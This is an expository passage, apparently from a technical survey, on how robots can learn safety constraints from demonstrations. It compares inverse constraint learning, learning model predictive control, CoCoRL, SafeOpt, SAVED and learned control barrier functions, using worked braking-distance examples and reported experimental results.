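Kim and colleagues tested the loop on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with 20 expert trajectories. In one test the robot had to stay below a speed of 0.75, and in another it had to stay on one side of a sloping line. After ten rounds, the error was 0.006 for the speed limit and 0.000 for the line's slope. However, they had specified in advance which quantity mattered and that the constraint was a linear function of it. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the loop no longer found the exact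 constraint, but its policy still got a higher reward than the noisy expert and was about as safe.

The loop needs a simulator because the early policies often violate the constraint. Going by the published settings, learning the speed limit took 20 rounds of 200,000 simulated steps, or four million in all. A real robot taking ten steps per second would have to run continuously for almost five days, and it would exceed the speed limit for much of the first day.

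### Why one task forbids too much

Many reinforcement learning methods reward the policy for acting somewhat randomly, which helps it discover better actions. Such a policy has some chance of visiting every state it can reach. In the regression above, every state that the expert never visited then has $p = 1$, and the constraint that fits best forbids all of them. If the hospital robot's expert only drove from the pharmacy to ward 3, the learned constraint forbids every other corridor. The robot can repeat that delivery safely, but the constraint is useless for deliveries to ward 5.

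Kim and colleagues therefore train on several tasks at once, with different rewards but the same dynamics and constraint. Step 2 trains one policy per task, and step 4 compares the states of all the policies with those of all the experts, so the learned constraint doesn't forbid a corridor that at least one expert used.

They tested this in a simulated maze with ten goals, one in each cell of the rightmost column of a 10-by-10 grid. Walls filled 36 of the 100 cells. The constraint learned from a single goal forbade all 36, but also 15 open cells, including seven of the ten goals. Averaging ten constraints, each learned from a different goal, still forbade 16 open cells, and taking their union forbade 33. The constraint trained jointly on all ten tasks matched the true map in every cell.

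Averaging fails because each of the ten constraints is learned from only one expert's routes. Each constraint therefore marks the other nine experts' routes as potentially unsafe, even though the full dataset contains evidence that they are safe.

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the learned constraint still works on tasks that nobody demonstrated. Under the first, the learner can identify the true constraint exactly, but it needs as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. All of these policies must be optimal and limited by the constraint. A 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves in each cell would require 400 policies.

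The second condition is that past and future tasks come at random from the same source. The number of demonstrated tasks required then grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. With a million candidates, the inequality in the proof requires about 875 tasks for us to be 95% sure that the learned constraint permits the expert's behaviour on at least 90% of new tasks. A tighter standard argument reduces this to about 160, because the learner discards any candidate that the expert violated in a demonstration. Either number is large for a team that pays for each demonstration. The corresponding bound on violations is an average over tasks, so it allows a policy that is badly unsafe on a few of them.

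### Marking only the distant states

Much of any policy's run is harmless. The hospital robot crosses a lot of empty floor before it reaches the door, and step 4 treats that floor as possibly unsafe wherever the expert took a slightly different path. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning (PUCL) for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions*, leave most of these states unlabelled. In positive-unlabelled learning, some training examples are labelled positive and the rest are unlabelled. Here the demonstrated states are positive, meaning safe, and the policy's states could be safe or unsafe.

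In each round, the method keeps only the policy's runs that beat the demonstration from the same starting point. In one test, a run had to be at least 3% shorter. The method marks a state in these runs as unsafe if the nearest demonstrated state is farther away than a threshold. To sharpen the boundary, it also marks one more state per run, the one closest to those already marked. A neural network then learns to separate the marked states from the demonstrated ones. Marked states stay in the training data for later rounds because the network otherwise tends to lose obstacles it found earlier.

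The threshold substitutes for knowledge about the obstacle, and Peng and Billard describe it as the user's belief about how large the unsafe area is. If the threshold is near zero, the method forbids almost everything the demonstrations did not cover, which recreates the single-task problem. If it is large, the method can overlook a hazard close to a demonstrated path.

They tested the method on position constraints for a robot arm's gripper. Four demonstrations were enough to learn the rough shape of an irregular obstacle in two dimensions. For tall cylinders in three dimensions, they used ten demonstrations, and the learned region contained 94% to nearly 100% of the truly unsafe space, depending on how they computed the policy. However, only 42% to 48% of the learned region was truly unsafe, and the arm still violated the true constraint in 0.15% to 0.47% of steps. A constraint learned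 from 19 demonstrations around four cylinders also kept the arm clear of the cylinders when it moved from new starting points to a new goal.

### Moving a constraint to another robot

If one expert covered enough ground, the habit of forbidding everything the expert did not do would stop being a defect. Qadri and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that the loop's first policy, trained without any constraint, has some chance of visiting every state. They also assume that the expert has some chance of visiting every state from which it can still avoid failure. The best classifier between the two then gives each state the cost

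$$c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state. If the policy goes somewhere twice as often as the expert, the cost is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Where the expert never goes, it is infinite. The only such states are those from which failure is certain, so one round of this ideal loop recovers the backward reachable set exactly. Yang and Sibai rely on the result when they use an inferred constraint to label training data for a barrier function.

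No real expert visits every state that is only just safe. Using many tasks makes coverage easier, because the experts only have to cover those states collectively. Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle, one agile and the other with less than half the speed and steering authority. They gave the learner about 200 demonstrations for each car, each with its own start and goal. The learned regions resembled the backward reachable sets computed by a numerical solver, and the less agile car's region was larger. Most errors were in areas where few demonstrations passed. More tasks would have helped, but each round trains a new policy for every task, so 200 tasks and five rounds already require about 1,000 training runs.

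A constraint learned this way therefore depends on the demonstrator's brakes. If the demonstrators drove a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², the learned constraint forbids every state closer to the wall than $v^2/8$, which is 50 metres at 20 m/s. The car from the earlier examples can stop from that speed in 25 metres, so it would be safe under this constraint but would have to slow down far earlier than necessary. If its destination lay inside the forbidden region, no policy could reach it without violating the constraint.

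Applying the car's constraint to a lorry is more dangerous than the reverse. The constraint allows the lorry to travel at 20 m/s until it is 25 metres from the wall, and a lorry that starts braking there hits the wall at about 14 m/s. To use the car's constraint safely, a planner has to treat the forbidden region itself as an obstacle and use the lorry's dynamics to work out when to brake to stay out of it. A filter that only checks whether the current state is allowed would detect the problem too late.

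Qadri and colleagues claim that even with such planning, a clumsy robot becomes too cautious if its constraint comes from a moderately agile one. Their lemma implies otherwise, as long as the robots differ only in how strongly they can act. The clumsy robot's backward reachable set then contains the agile robot's. The clumsy robot has to stay out of its own set anyway, so avoiding the smaller one adds no restriction. In the example, the lorry has to start braking at 50 metres whether the planner uses the wall or the car's constraint.

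To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each of several robots and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. With the car and the lorry, this leaves the car's region, so the result is only as tight as the most agile robot allows. The method also removes any state that one of the learned constraints wrongly permits, so each extra robot adds a chance of losing states that belong in the failure set.

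### Replacing the simulator with a learned model

Counterfactual KKT, a method by Zhang and colleagues, learns the constraint without a simulator. It trains a neural network on the expert's recorded transitions to predict the next state from the current state and action. How it uses this model depends on whether the engineers know the form of the constraint.

#### When the form is known

If only one number in the constraint is unknown, the method substitutes the learned model into the KKT conditions, which a locally optimal trajectory must satisfy, and solves for that number. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had to stay at positions of −3.0 or above, and the method estimated this limit as −2.98 from a single expert trajectory. For BlockedAnt, a version of the four-legged robot with the same limit in this experiment, the estimate was −2.05.

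Both errors are cautious because they forbid a strip of safe ground, 0.02 wide for HalfCheetah and 0.95 wide for BlockedAnt. The estimate for a swimming robot was also cautious, giving the obstacle a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.20. The estimate for a quadcopter was exact.

The main baseline, an earlier method called ICSDICE, fitted the same one-number constraint using extra data from policies that might violate it. It estimated HalfCheetah's limit at −1.23, which is very cautious, and BlockedAnt's at −3.99. On BlockedAnt, the two methods' estimates were almost equally far from the true limit, but the baseline's would let the robot go nearly one unit past it.

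BlockedAnt's demonstrations fitted the KKT conditions less well than the others, which Zhang and colleagues think may explain the larger error. A team can check this fit without knowing the true constraint, so a poor fit can at least serve as a warning. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a small change in the learned dynamics changes the estimated limit by at most a constant multiple of that change, but the constant depends on the problem and could be large.

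#### When the form is unknown

Without a known form, a second neural network represents the constraint, and the method has to generate its own examples of what the expert avoided:

1. Take a stretch of 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Add random noise to the expert's actions in 64 different ways, and use the learned model to predict where each version would lead.
3. Score each version by its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of how much reward could follow from its last state. Score the expert's own actions the same way.
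4. Keep the versions that score higher than the expert.
5. Train the constraint network so that its average value along each kept version is clearly positive, meaning unsafe, while its values on the expert's states stay at or just below zero.

A lemma justifies step 4 by extending the argument about better runs to short stretches of a run. If a higher-scoring version of a stretch broke no constraint, the robot could follow it for 24 steps and then continue in the best permitted way. The whole run would be safe and better than the expert's, which is impossible if the expert's was the best safe run.

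The lemma assumes a globally optimal expert, exact dynamics and an exact value for the last state. Suppose a stretch ends with the car 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, too close to stop. The exact value of that last state is minus infinity, which rules the stretch out. In practice, the value comes from a network trained only on the expert's states, from which a crash was always avoidable, so the network may assign the last state a high value. The method would then mark the whole stretch as unsafe, including its first states, from which the car could still have stopped.

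The learned dynamics may also be less accurate on the generated runs than on the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues call the generated runs close to the demonstrations, but for the walking robots they add noise with a standard deviation of 2 to actions that range from −1 to 1. At least 62% of the altered commands therefore end up at one of the limits. A dynamics model trained only on an expert's measured movements may have seen few such commands.

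Even so, the selection worked well when Zhang and colleagues checked it against the true constraints. Between 92% and 100% of the kept versions contained at least one real violation. The individual states were less reliable, and on one task a quarter of them were safe. The check used the model's predicted states, so it doesn't show that a real robot would have reached them.

The two training signals offset each other's errors. When Zhang and colleagues trained the network on the generated runs alone, it rejected every transition in a test set. Trained with only the KKT-based terms on the expert's data, it was too permissive on four of five tasks. On Ant, it accepted 99% of transitions when the true constraint allowed 77%. The full method accepted 68% on Ant and erred on the cautious side on all five tasks. Its KKT terms are approximate and treat each step separately, because training on the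 exact conditions for whole trajectories broke down numerically.

#### What 50,000 transitions bought

Zhang and colleagues used 50,000 expert transitions from 50 trajectories for each of the five tasks. They then trained a policy under the learned constraint and counted how many steps of a 1,000-step run violated the true constraint. Hopper has one leg and Walker has two. BlockedAnt's constraint here limited joint speeds, whereas in the one-trajectory experiment it limited position.

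| Robot | Hidden constraint | Counterfactual KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 2.8 | 87.5 |
| BlockedAnt | Joint speeds | 15.3 | 82.3 |
| BlockedHopper | Angle of the foot joint | 17.6 | 110.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Position | 54.3 | 83.0 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 74.3 | 170.1 |

The improvement is large on the first three tasks, though the baseline's results varied widely between training runs. On Walker, an imitation method had only 37.6 violating steps but earned much less reward.

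It is hard to tell how much of this safety comes from the learned constraint. On BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, the network scored a random unsafe state higher than a random safe one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The final policies learned from the expert's 50 trajectories and 200,000 transitions from a poorer policy, after the constraint had filtered out suspicious transitions. A policy that learned mostly from the expert would be fairly safe even with a mediocre filter. The comparisons don't include plain behaviour cloning on the 50 trajectories, which would have shown how much the filter adds.

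The claim to need no unsafe data also needs qualifying, because some of those 200,000 transitions broke the constraint. The policy used them, although the constraint network did not.

The method is sensitive to the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a network trained to predict it, violations on HalfCheetah rose from 54.3 to 133.5 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well lowered them to 51.1, but this requires the true reward's slope, which a team that doesn't know the reward wouldn't have.

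### Judging safety without recovering a constraint

SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros published in 2026, doesn't try to find the constraint. While the robot practises, a classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the demonstrations. The learner then values each step at roughly

$$\phi(s)\, r + (1 - \phi(s)) \log \phi(s),$$

where $r$ is the task reward. With a reward of 1, a state that looks 90% like the demonstrations is worth 0.89. At 50% it is worth 0.15, and at 10% it is worth −1.97. The learner adds up these values over future steps, so an action that leads from an unfamiliar state back to familiar ones scores well. This encourages the robot to recover after a mistake. A further term discourages the learner from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated one.

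Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, all with a safety cost of zero. The table lists reward first, then cost. VICRL is a version of the constraint-learning loop. The imitation method learns only to copy the demonstrations, and the last method ignores safety.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
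| Reach a goal among hazards | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press the right button | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL always had a lower cost than the unconstrained method, by 30% to 92%, and it had the lowest cost of the learners in the table on the first task. VICRL did clearly better on the circle task, where it earned about the same reward as SafeQIL at less than a fifth of the cost. The constraint in that task consists only of boundaries, which may be easy to learn explicitly. VICRL also had lower costs on the last two tasks, but its rewards were strongly negative. SafeQIL's rewards were negative there too, so neither method did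 those tasks well. No learner came close to the demonstrators, who did all four tasks without any violations.

It is also unclear whether the extra term makes SafeQIL safer. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it on the first task, the average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, although the results varied more across the three training runs.

SafeQIL's classifier resembles a constraint learned from one task, since both penalize whatever the expert didn't do. SafeQIL's penalty is gradual and a large enough reward can outweigh it, so the robot is less likely to freeze but may trade safety for reward. Because SafeQIL blends the penalty with the reward for one task, a team can't reuse the result in a planner with a new goal. The robot would have to practise again, and Papadopoulos and Vouros do nothing to prevent violations during practice.

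### What a known form is worth

Knowing something about the constraint in advance can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. The table lists what the engineers supplied besides the demonstrations. All of them also supplied the reward.

| Experiment | Also supplied | Demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, HalfCheetah | A position limit with one unknown number | 1 | Limit wrong by 0.02 |
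| Kim and colleagues, Ant's speed | A simulator and a linear speed limit | 20 | Limit wrong by 0.006 |
| Peng and Billard, cylinders | A simulator and a distance threshold | 10 | Over half the forbidden region was safe |
| Zhang and colleagues, HalfCheetah | Nothing | 50 | 54.3 violating steps per 1,000 |
| Qadri and colleagues, car | A simulator | About 200 for each car | Approximate backward reachable set |

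The two HalfCheetah rows are the closest comparison because the hidden limit was the same. One trajectory was enough to locate it almost exactly when the constraint was specified in advance as a position limit. Without that specification, the robot was still out of bounds 5% of the time after learning from 50 trajectories. This difference somewhat overstates the benefit of knowing the constraint's form, because many of the remaining violations probably come from the policy training rather than the learned constraint. The network ranked safe and unsafe states correctly 99% of the time on this task, and it forbade too much rather than too little.

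A limit defined by a single number takes little data to learn, because once the expert reaches it at one point, the learner knows where it is everywhere. A neural network can take a different shape in each part of the space, so the data have to cover every part.

The saving depends on assuming the right form, and the demonstrations may not reveal that the form is wrong. Suppose a team assumes that a safe following distance is a fixed number of seconds of travel. A driver in a hurry, who keeps the shortest gap they consider safe, follows at 40 metres when driving at 20 m/s. This sets the number at two seconds, so the learned rule requires 60 metres at 30 m/s, a speed nobody demonstrated. That may be sensible if the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than the follower. But if the driver was leaving room to stop for something stationary, the distance should grow with the square of the speed, a rule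 that fits the same demonstration equally well but gives about 90 metres at 30 m/s.

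## Using demonstrations as a starting safe set

To infer a constraint, a learner usually has to know what the demonstrator wanted and how well they pursued it. A team can avoid needing this information by treating the demonstrated behaviour as safe and letting the robot depart from it only where a further assumption implies that the departure is also safe. The demonstrator can then be slow or clumsy, as long as the demonstrations are safe.

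### Ending every plan on an earlier run

Many robots use model predictive control. At each step, the robot uses a model of the dynamics to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again. A plan can look safe only because it ends before the crash, like the recording that stops with the car 15 metres from the wall at 20 m/s.

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, solve this problem by requiring every plan to end in a state from an earlier successful run. A run is successful if it broke no constraint and reached a goal where the robot can stay. Each of its states therefore has a known safe continuation, namely the rest of the recording. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all these states, the planner chooses $N$ actions to minimise

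$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} h(x_k, u_k) + Q(x_N), \qquad x_N \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Here $h$ is the cost of one step, and $Q(x_N)$ is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from $x_N$ in any earlier run. The plan must also satisfy the constraints, which the engineers have to supply.

Rosolia and Borrelli prove that the planner never runs out of safe plans:

1. Every run begins in the same state, so at the start the robot can copy the first $N$ steps of an earlier run. At least one valid plan exists.
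2. Suppose the robot has a valid plan and carries out its first action. If the model is exact, the robot arrives where the plan predicted, and the other $N-1$ actions still lead to a recorded state. The recording also contains the action that came next. Adding it to the end gives a new valid plan of $N$ steps.

A similar argument shows that no run costs more than the one before.

One successful run is enough to start. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest a lap at very low speed. Recordings of a slow car don't show when to brake at high speed, but here the planner can calculate that from its model of the car. Suppose that in the only recording, the car approaches a wall at 5 m/s, starts braking 4 metres away and stops just in time. The planner plans one second ahead, and its model includes the fact that the brakes can deliver 8 m/s². On the next run, the car can reach almost 13 m/s,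 because one second of full braking brings it back to 5 m/s, a speed in the recording. That second of braking takes 9 metres and the recorded stop takes another 4, so the car must start braking at least 13 metres from the wall. The run after that can approach 21 m/s, since its plans can end in the states recorded at 13 m/s.

In a simulated test, a car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a goal. A brute-force search found a first run of 39 steps. The next four runs took 21, 18, 17 and 16 steps, and a separate solver that started from the 16-step run could not improve on it. In another version, the planner had a correct model of the car except for its maximum acceleration, which it did not know. It estimated this limit over several runs and again got down to 16 steps.

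The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the slow car in the recording can still stop in its 4 metres. But the faster car, which starts braking at 13 m/s when it is 13 metres from the wall, hits it at about 8 m/s. Rosolia and Borrelli acknowledge that all their guarantees are lost under disturbances.

Later versions restore a guarantee for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and action. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) builds the safe set from all the states that the permitted disturbances could have led to, not just those the robot visited. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) uses recorded runs to approximate such a set. A few runs on calm days would approximate it badly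 because they would include no strong gusts.

### Why averaging states can fail

The recorded states are separate points, and a planner that has to reach one of them exactly needs a lot of computation. One shortcut is to fill the gaps by accepting any weighted average of recorded states. These averages form the convex hull of the states, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three.

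*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) shows that the shortcut is valid if the dynamics are linear and the constraints are convex, meaning that any point between two permitted points is also permitted. If a robot starts halfway between two recorded states and applies the average of the actions that followed them, it ends up halfway between the two next states because the dynamics are linear. It can repeat this all the way to the goal, and every state on the way is permitted because the constraints are convex.

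Obstacles can violate the second condition. Suppose one run passes a pillar two metres to its left and another passes two metres to its right. Both are safe, but the midpoint between them is inside the pillar. Cloned policies fail in the same way when they average left and right turns. A car's steering also makes its dynamics nonlinear, so the argument can fail even on an empty road. Rosolia and Borrelli say that the guarantees generally don't hold when convex hulls are used for nonlinear systems, although they report using convex hulls successfully to race a car in real time.

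### Mixing policies instead of states

CoCoRL, the method by Lindner and colleagues that accepts weighted mixes of demonstrated policies, also relies on a convex hull, but it averages what policies do over whole runs. In the pillar example, the robot mixes the two routes by tossing a coin before setting off and then following either the left route or the right one, so it never drives down the middle.

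The safety argument takes one line. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the average feature totals of two demonstrated policies, and let a constraint limit a weighted sum of those totals, $\phi \cdot f$, to a budget $\xi$. If a coin picks the first policy with probability $\lambda$, then

$$\phi \cdot \big(\lambda f_1 + (1-\lambda) f_2\big) = \lambda\, \phi \cdot f_1 + (1-\lambda)\, \phi \cdot f_2 \le \xi .$$

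The inequality holds because each policy is within the budget on its own. Neither $\phi$ nor $\xi$ has to be known, and the demonstrators' goals don't appear at all.

Suppose that driver A spends an average of 8 seconds per trip too close to other cars and 2 seconds over the speed limit, while driver B averages 2 and 18 seconds. If the safety limits are linear in these averages and both drivers meet them, then anyone who averages 5 and 10 seconds also meets them, because that point is halfway between A and B. The new driver can take a route that neither A nor B has driven.

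Whether the method rejects an unsafe policy depends on the choice of features. If the features include the time spent in each place, a policy that drives into the pillar lies outside the hull, because it spends time where neither demonstrator did. But if the only feature is the car's average sideways position, that policy has the same average as the coin-tosser, so the method would accept it. This choice of feature violates the assumption that costs are linear in the features, because the cost of hitting the pillar is not proportional to sideways position.

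The hull can also be too strict. A driver who averages 1 second of each offence is better than both A and B, but is not on the line between them. The method rejects this driver because it doesn't assume that less time over the limit is always acceptable. A hidden constraint could require a minimum speed, for example. Engineers who are sure that smaller totals are never less safe could also accept every policy below the hull.

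With few demonstrations, the hull may contain almost nothing. It takes at least $d + 1$ demonstrated policies to enclose any volume in a space of $d$ features. With two policies and five features, the hull is only a line segment, and a new policy's five feature averages would have to form a point on it.

### Safe on average

CoCoRL guarantees that average costs stay within their budgets, but the cost of individual runs can vary widely. Suppose that every demonstrator spends 6 seconds of each trip too close to the car in front. A policy that keeps its distance on nine trips and tailgates for 60 seconds on the tenth has the same average, so the method can accept it. This matters when one long lapse does more harm than several short ones. A minute of continuous tailgating, for example, may be much more dangerous than ten 6-second lapses, but both add the same amount to the average.

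The exception is a cost that is never negative and averages exactly zero for every demonstrator, because any mix of the demonstrators then averages zero too.

The argument also uses each demonstrator's true averages, and a team has only estimates. If luck makes a demonstrator's tailgating look worse than it really is, the hull extends too far and can include policies that exceed the budget. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed to keep this excess small, but their proof leaves out a square, so the number can be too low. A standard bound for averages, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

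$$n \ge \frac{\log(mk/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

runs from each demonstrator. Here $m$ is the number of constraints, $k$ is the number of demonstrators, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong, and $\eta$ is the permitted excess as a fraction of the highest cost a run could have. With three constraints, ten demonstrators, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, each demonstrator has to provide 320 runs. With five runs each, the bound only ensures that the excess is below 80% of the highest possible cost, which is useless. The bound covers the worst case, and demonstrators whose runs are all much alike would need fewer.

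### CoCoRL at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator, where a car had to cross a four-way intersection. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the learner then had to go straight on. In a second test, the other drivers were defensive during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards.

CoCoRL satisfied the constraints in both tests. Idealised imitation, which reused the demonstrators' policies, was unsafe among the aggressive drivers. A policy that keeps a comfortable distance from cautious drivers may often get too close to reckless ones. CoCoRL transfers the limits on the averages rather than the policies, then searches for a policy that meets those limits in the new traffic.

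CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to do the task well. When the hull was small, the search occasionally failed to find a policy inside it, and the car fell back on a default controller that stops before the intersection and stays there. This is safe in the simulator, but it means that some of the runs counted as safe are ones in which the car never entered the intersection.

Lindner and colleagues also tested inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that explains the demonstrations. The resulting policies mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the task. Part of the problem is that some constraints can't be expressed as a reward. Suppose a robot has two actions and may use each at most half the time, so it has to choose between them at random with equal probability. This behaviour is optimal only if both actions have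 the same reward, but then always choosing the first action is also optimal, even though it breaks the limit.

### Stepping outward from one safe controller

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) explores controller settings rather than states or policies in general. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used it to tune a quadrotor, starting from one controller that flew safely but poorly. In each experiment, they tried new settings and scored the flight's performance, counting any score below a threshold $J_{\min}$ as unsafe.

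To try untested settings safely, the algorithm has to assume that similar settings get similar scores. In the original version, engineers specify the most the score can change per unit of change in the settings. Suppose the first controller scores 10, the threshold is 4 and the score changes by at most 3 per unit. Any setting within 2 units is then safe. If the robot tests a setting 2 units away and gets a score of 13, everything within 3 units of that setting is safe too. But if the score can actually change by 6 per unit, that test could have produced a score of −2.

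Berkenkamp and colleagues replace this limit with a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that Qiu and colleagues use to map constraints. It estimates the score $\mu(a)$ of each setting $a$ and the uncertainty $\sigma(a)$. The algorithm considers a setting safe if

$$\mu(a) - \beta\,\sigma(a) \ge J_{\min},$$

with $\beta = 2$ in their experiments. Among the safe settings, it considers those that might be the best and those that might show further settings to be safe, then tests the one with the most uncertain score. The assumption about smoothness is now part of the Gaussian process, whose covariance function determines how quickly the score is expected to vary.

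Berkenkamp and colleagues report no failures during the quadrotor experiments, but the rule does allow some risk. If the model is correct, a setting that only just passes has about a 2.3% chance of scoring below the threshold. In 30 independent tests of such settings, the chance of at least one unsafe score would be about 50%. Most tests should be safer than this, because the algorithm doesn't always choose settings that barely pass. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the threshold because unstable controllers usually score much lower than stable ones.

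SafeOpt can start from a single safe setting, but according to *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), it may never reach the best one. If gentle and aggressive settings both fly well but everything in between makes the robot wobble and fall, SafeOpt cannot get from one safe region to the other. The algorithm in that paper avoids this problem by requiring more safe settings at the start. When the constraints are linear, the number required is proportional to the number of adjustable parameters. A demonstration from the other safe region would also help, so two very different safe controllers can be more useful than twenty similar ones.

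Other researchers have changed how the algorithm chooses its tests. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) picks the setting that should reveal the most about which other settings are safe. It still needs a safe start, and *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) also requires a set of known safe points.

### Learning the model as well

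Learning Model Predictive Control needs an exact model, which a team often doesn't have. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) instead learns a model from the demonstrations and updates it as the robot practises. Five neural networks predict the next state, and disagreement between them indicates where data are scarce. Engineers still have to provide a way to check whether any given state breaks a constraint.

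SAVED simulates each candidate plan several times with the learned model and rejects it for either of two reasons:

- In any of the simulations, the plan ends farther than a distance $\alpha$ from every state on a past successful run.
- More than a fraction $1 - \beta$ of the simulations break a constraint. This $\beta$ is a required probability of safety, unlike the one in SafeOpt.

Learning Model Predictive Control adds the states from each successful run to its safe set. Robey and colleagues similarly surround demonstrated states with small balls to learn barrier functions, and compare the result to this safe set.

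The distance $\alpha$ makes planning practical, since a robot with an uncertain model can't aim for an exact state. But a state near a safe one may be unsafe. A car at 20 m/s can stop for an obstacle 26 metres away but not for one 24 metres away, so with an $\alpha$ of 3 metres, a recorded state at 26 metres would allow a plan to end at 24. The second check wouldn't catch this, because it covers only the states within the plan and the crash happens after the plan ends. In tests with a simulated obstacle, a large $\alpha$ led the robot into unsafe areas early in training, while a very small one left it barely able to explore.

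Thananjeyan and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations for each of four simulated navigation tasks, three of which had obstacles. SAVED broke no constraints during training on any of them. In the tasks with obstacles, the researchers set $\beta = 1$, so a single simulated collision was enough to reject a plan. Lowering $\beta$ caused many more collisions. On one of these tasks, SAVED still reached the goal consistently with 20 demonstrations, and sometimes with 10.

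Three competing learning methods also mostly kept to the constraints in the first 100 training runs but never completed a task. Judged only by violations, they would have looked almost as good as SAVED. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the requirement to end near past successes, SAVED completed far fewer runs, especially around obstacles.

They also trained a real surgical robot to tie a knot. They wrote one motion by hand and added small random variations to it to produce 100 demonstrations, so the data was less varied than that number suggests. The robot had to stay within a tube of 1 centimetre around the demonstrated path. With $\beta = 0.8$, the planner accepted plans in which up to a fifth of the simulations left the tube, because a stricter setting would have made it hard to explore such a narrow space. Over 50 training runs, which took about an hour, the robot succeeded more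 than 75% of the time and occasionally left the tube. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials and averaged 22 steps for the learned part, compared with 34 in the demonstrations.

Leaving the tube did no harm in this experiment because it used a model instead of a patient. In an operation, the same settings would put the patient at real risk during every training run. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave safety guarantees to future work, so the 20 clean trials are only empirical evidence of safety.

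A second task, in which the same robot had to trace a figure of eight, revealed a different limitation. SAVED found a shortcut where the path crosses itself. Every state on the shortcut was close to a demonstrated one and inside the tube, so neither check rejected it. The team had to split the figure into two parts and train on each separately.

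## Learning a barrier function from demonstrations

SAVED accepts a plan that ends close to a demonstrated state, even if the robot has no safe action left there. A control barrier function is a single function of the state that defines a safe set. It rules out such plans by requiring that, from every state in the set, some available action keeps the robot inside.

### The barrier inequality

Robey and colleagues consider robots whose state changes at the rate

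$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $f(x)$ is the change that would happen anyway and $g(x)u$ is the effect of the action $u$. Many vehicle models have this form. The safe set contains the states where $h(x) \ge 0$. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set and just around it, some permitted action satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

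The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the action. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function chosen by the engineers, with $\alpha(0)=0$. At the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is zero, the action must stop $h$ from falling. Further inside, $h$ may fall, and the larger $h$ is, the faster it may fall.

For the car approaching a wall, the reachability value $h = d - v^2/16$ works. With $\alpha(h) = h$ and braking at $b$ m/s², the inequality becomes

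$$b \ge 8\left(1 - \frac{h}{v}\right).$$

At 20 m/s, the car does not have to brake 45 metres from the wall, but it must brake at 4 m/s² at 35 metres and at the full 8 m/s² at 25 metres. The rate at which $h$ falls per second is never greater than the current value of $h$, so at least 37% of $h$ remains after each second and it never reaches zero.

Distance alone would not work, because if $h = d$, then $h$ falls at the car's speed, which the brakes can't change instantly. At 10 metres and 20 m/s, $h$ falls by 20 per second whatever the driver does, but the inequality allows a fall of only 10. Robey and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that learned to classify states as safe or unsafe, because its training did not ensure that the robot had an action that would keep it in the safe states.

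### From inequality to safety filter

Once engineers have a barrier function, they can put it between any controller and the robot. At each moment the controller proposes an action $u_{\text{ref}}$, and the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0 .$$

This is a quadratic program because the objective is a squared distance and the constraint is linear in $u$. Computers can solve small problems of this kind quickly enough to do so at every control step. At 35 metres and 20 m/s, the program raises a proposed braking of 1 m/s² to 4 m/s² and leaves a proposed 6 m/s² unchanged.

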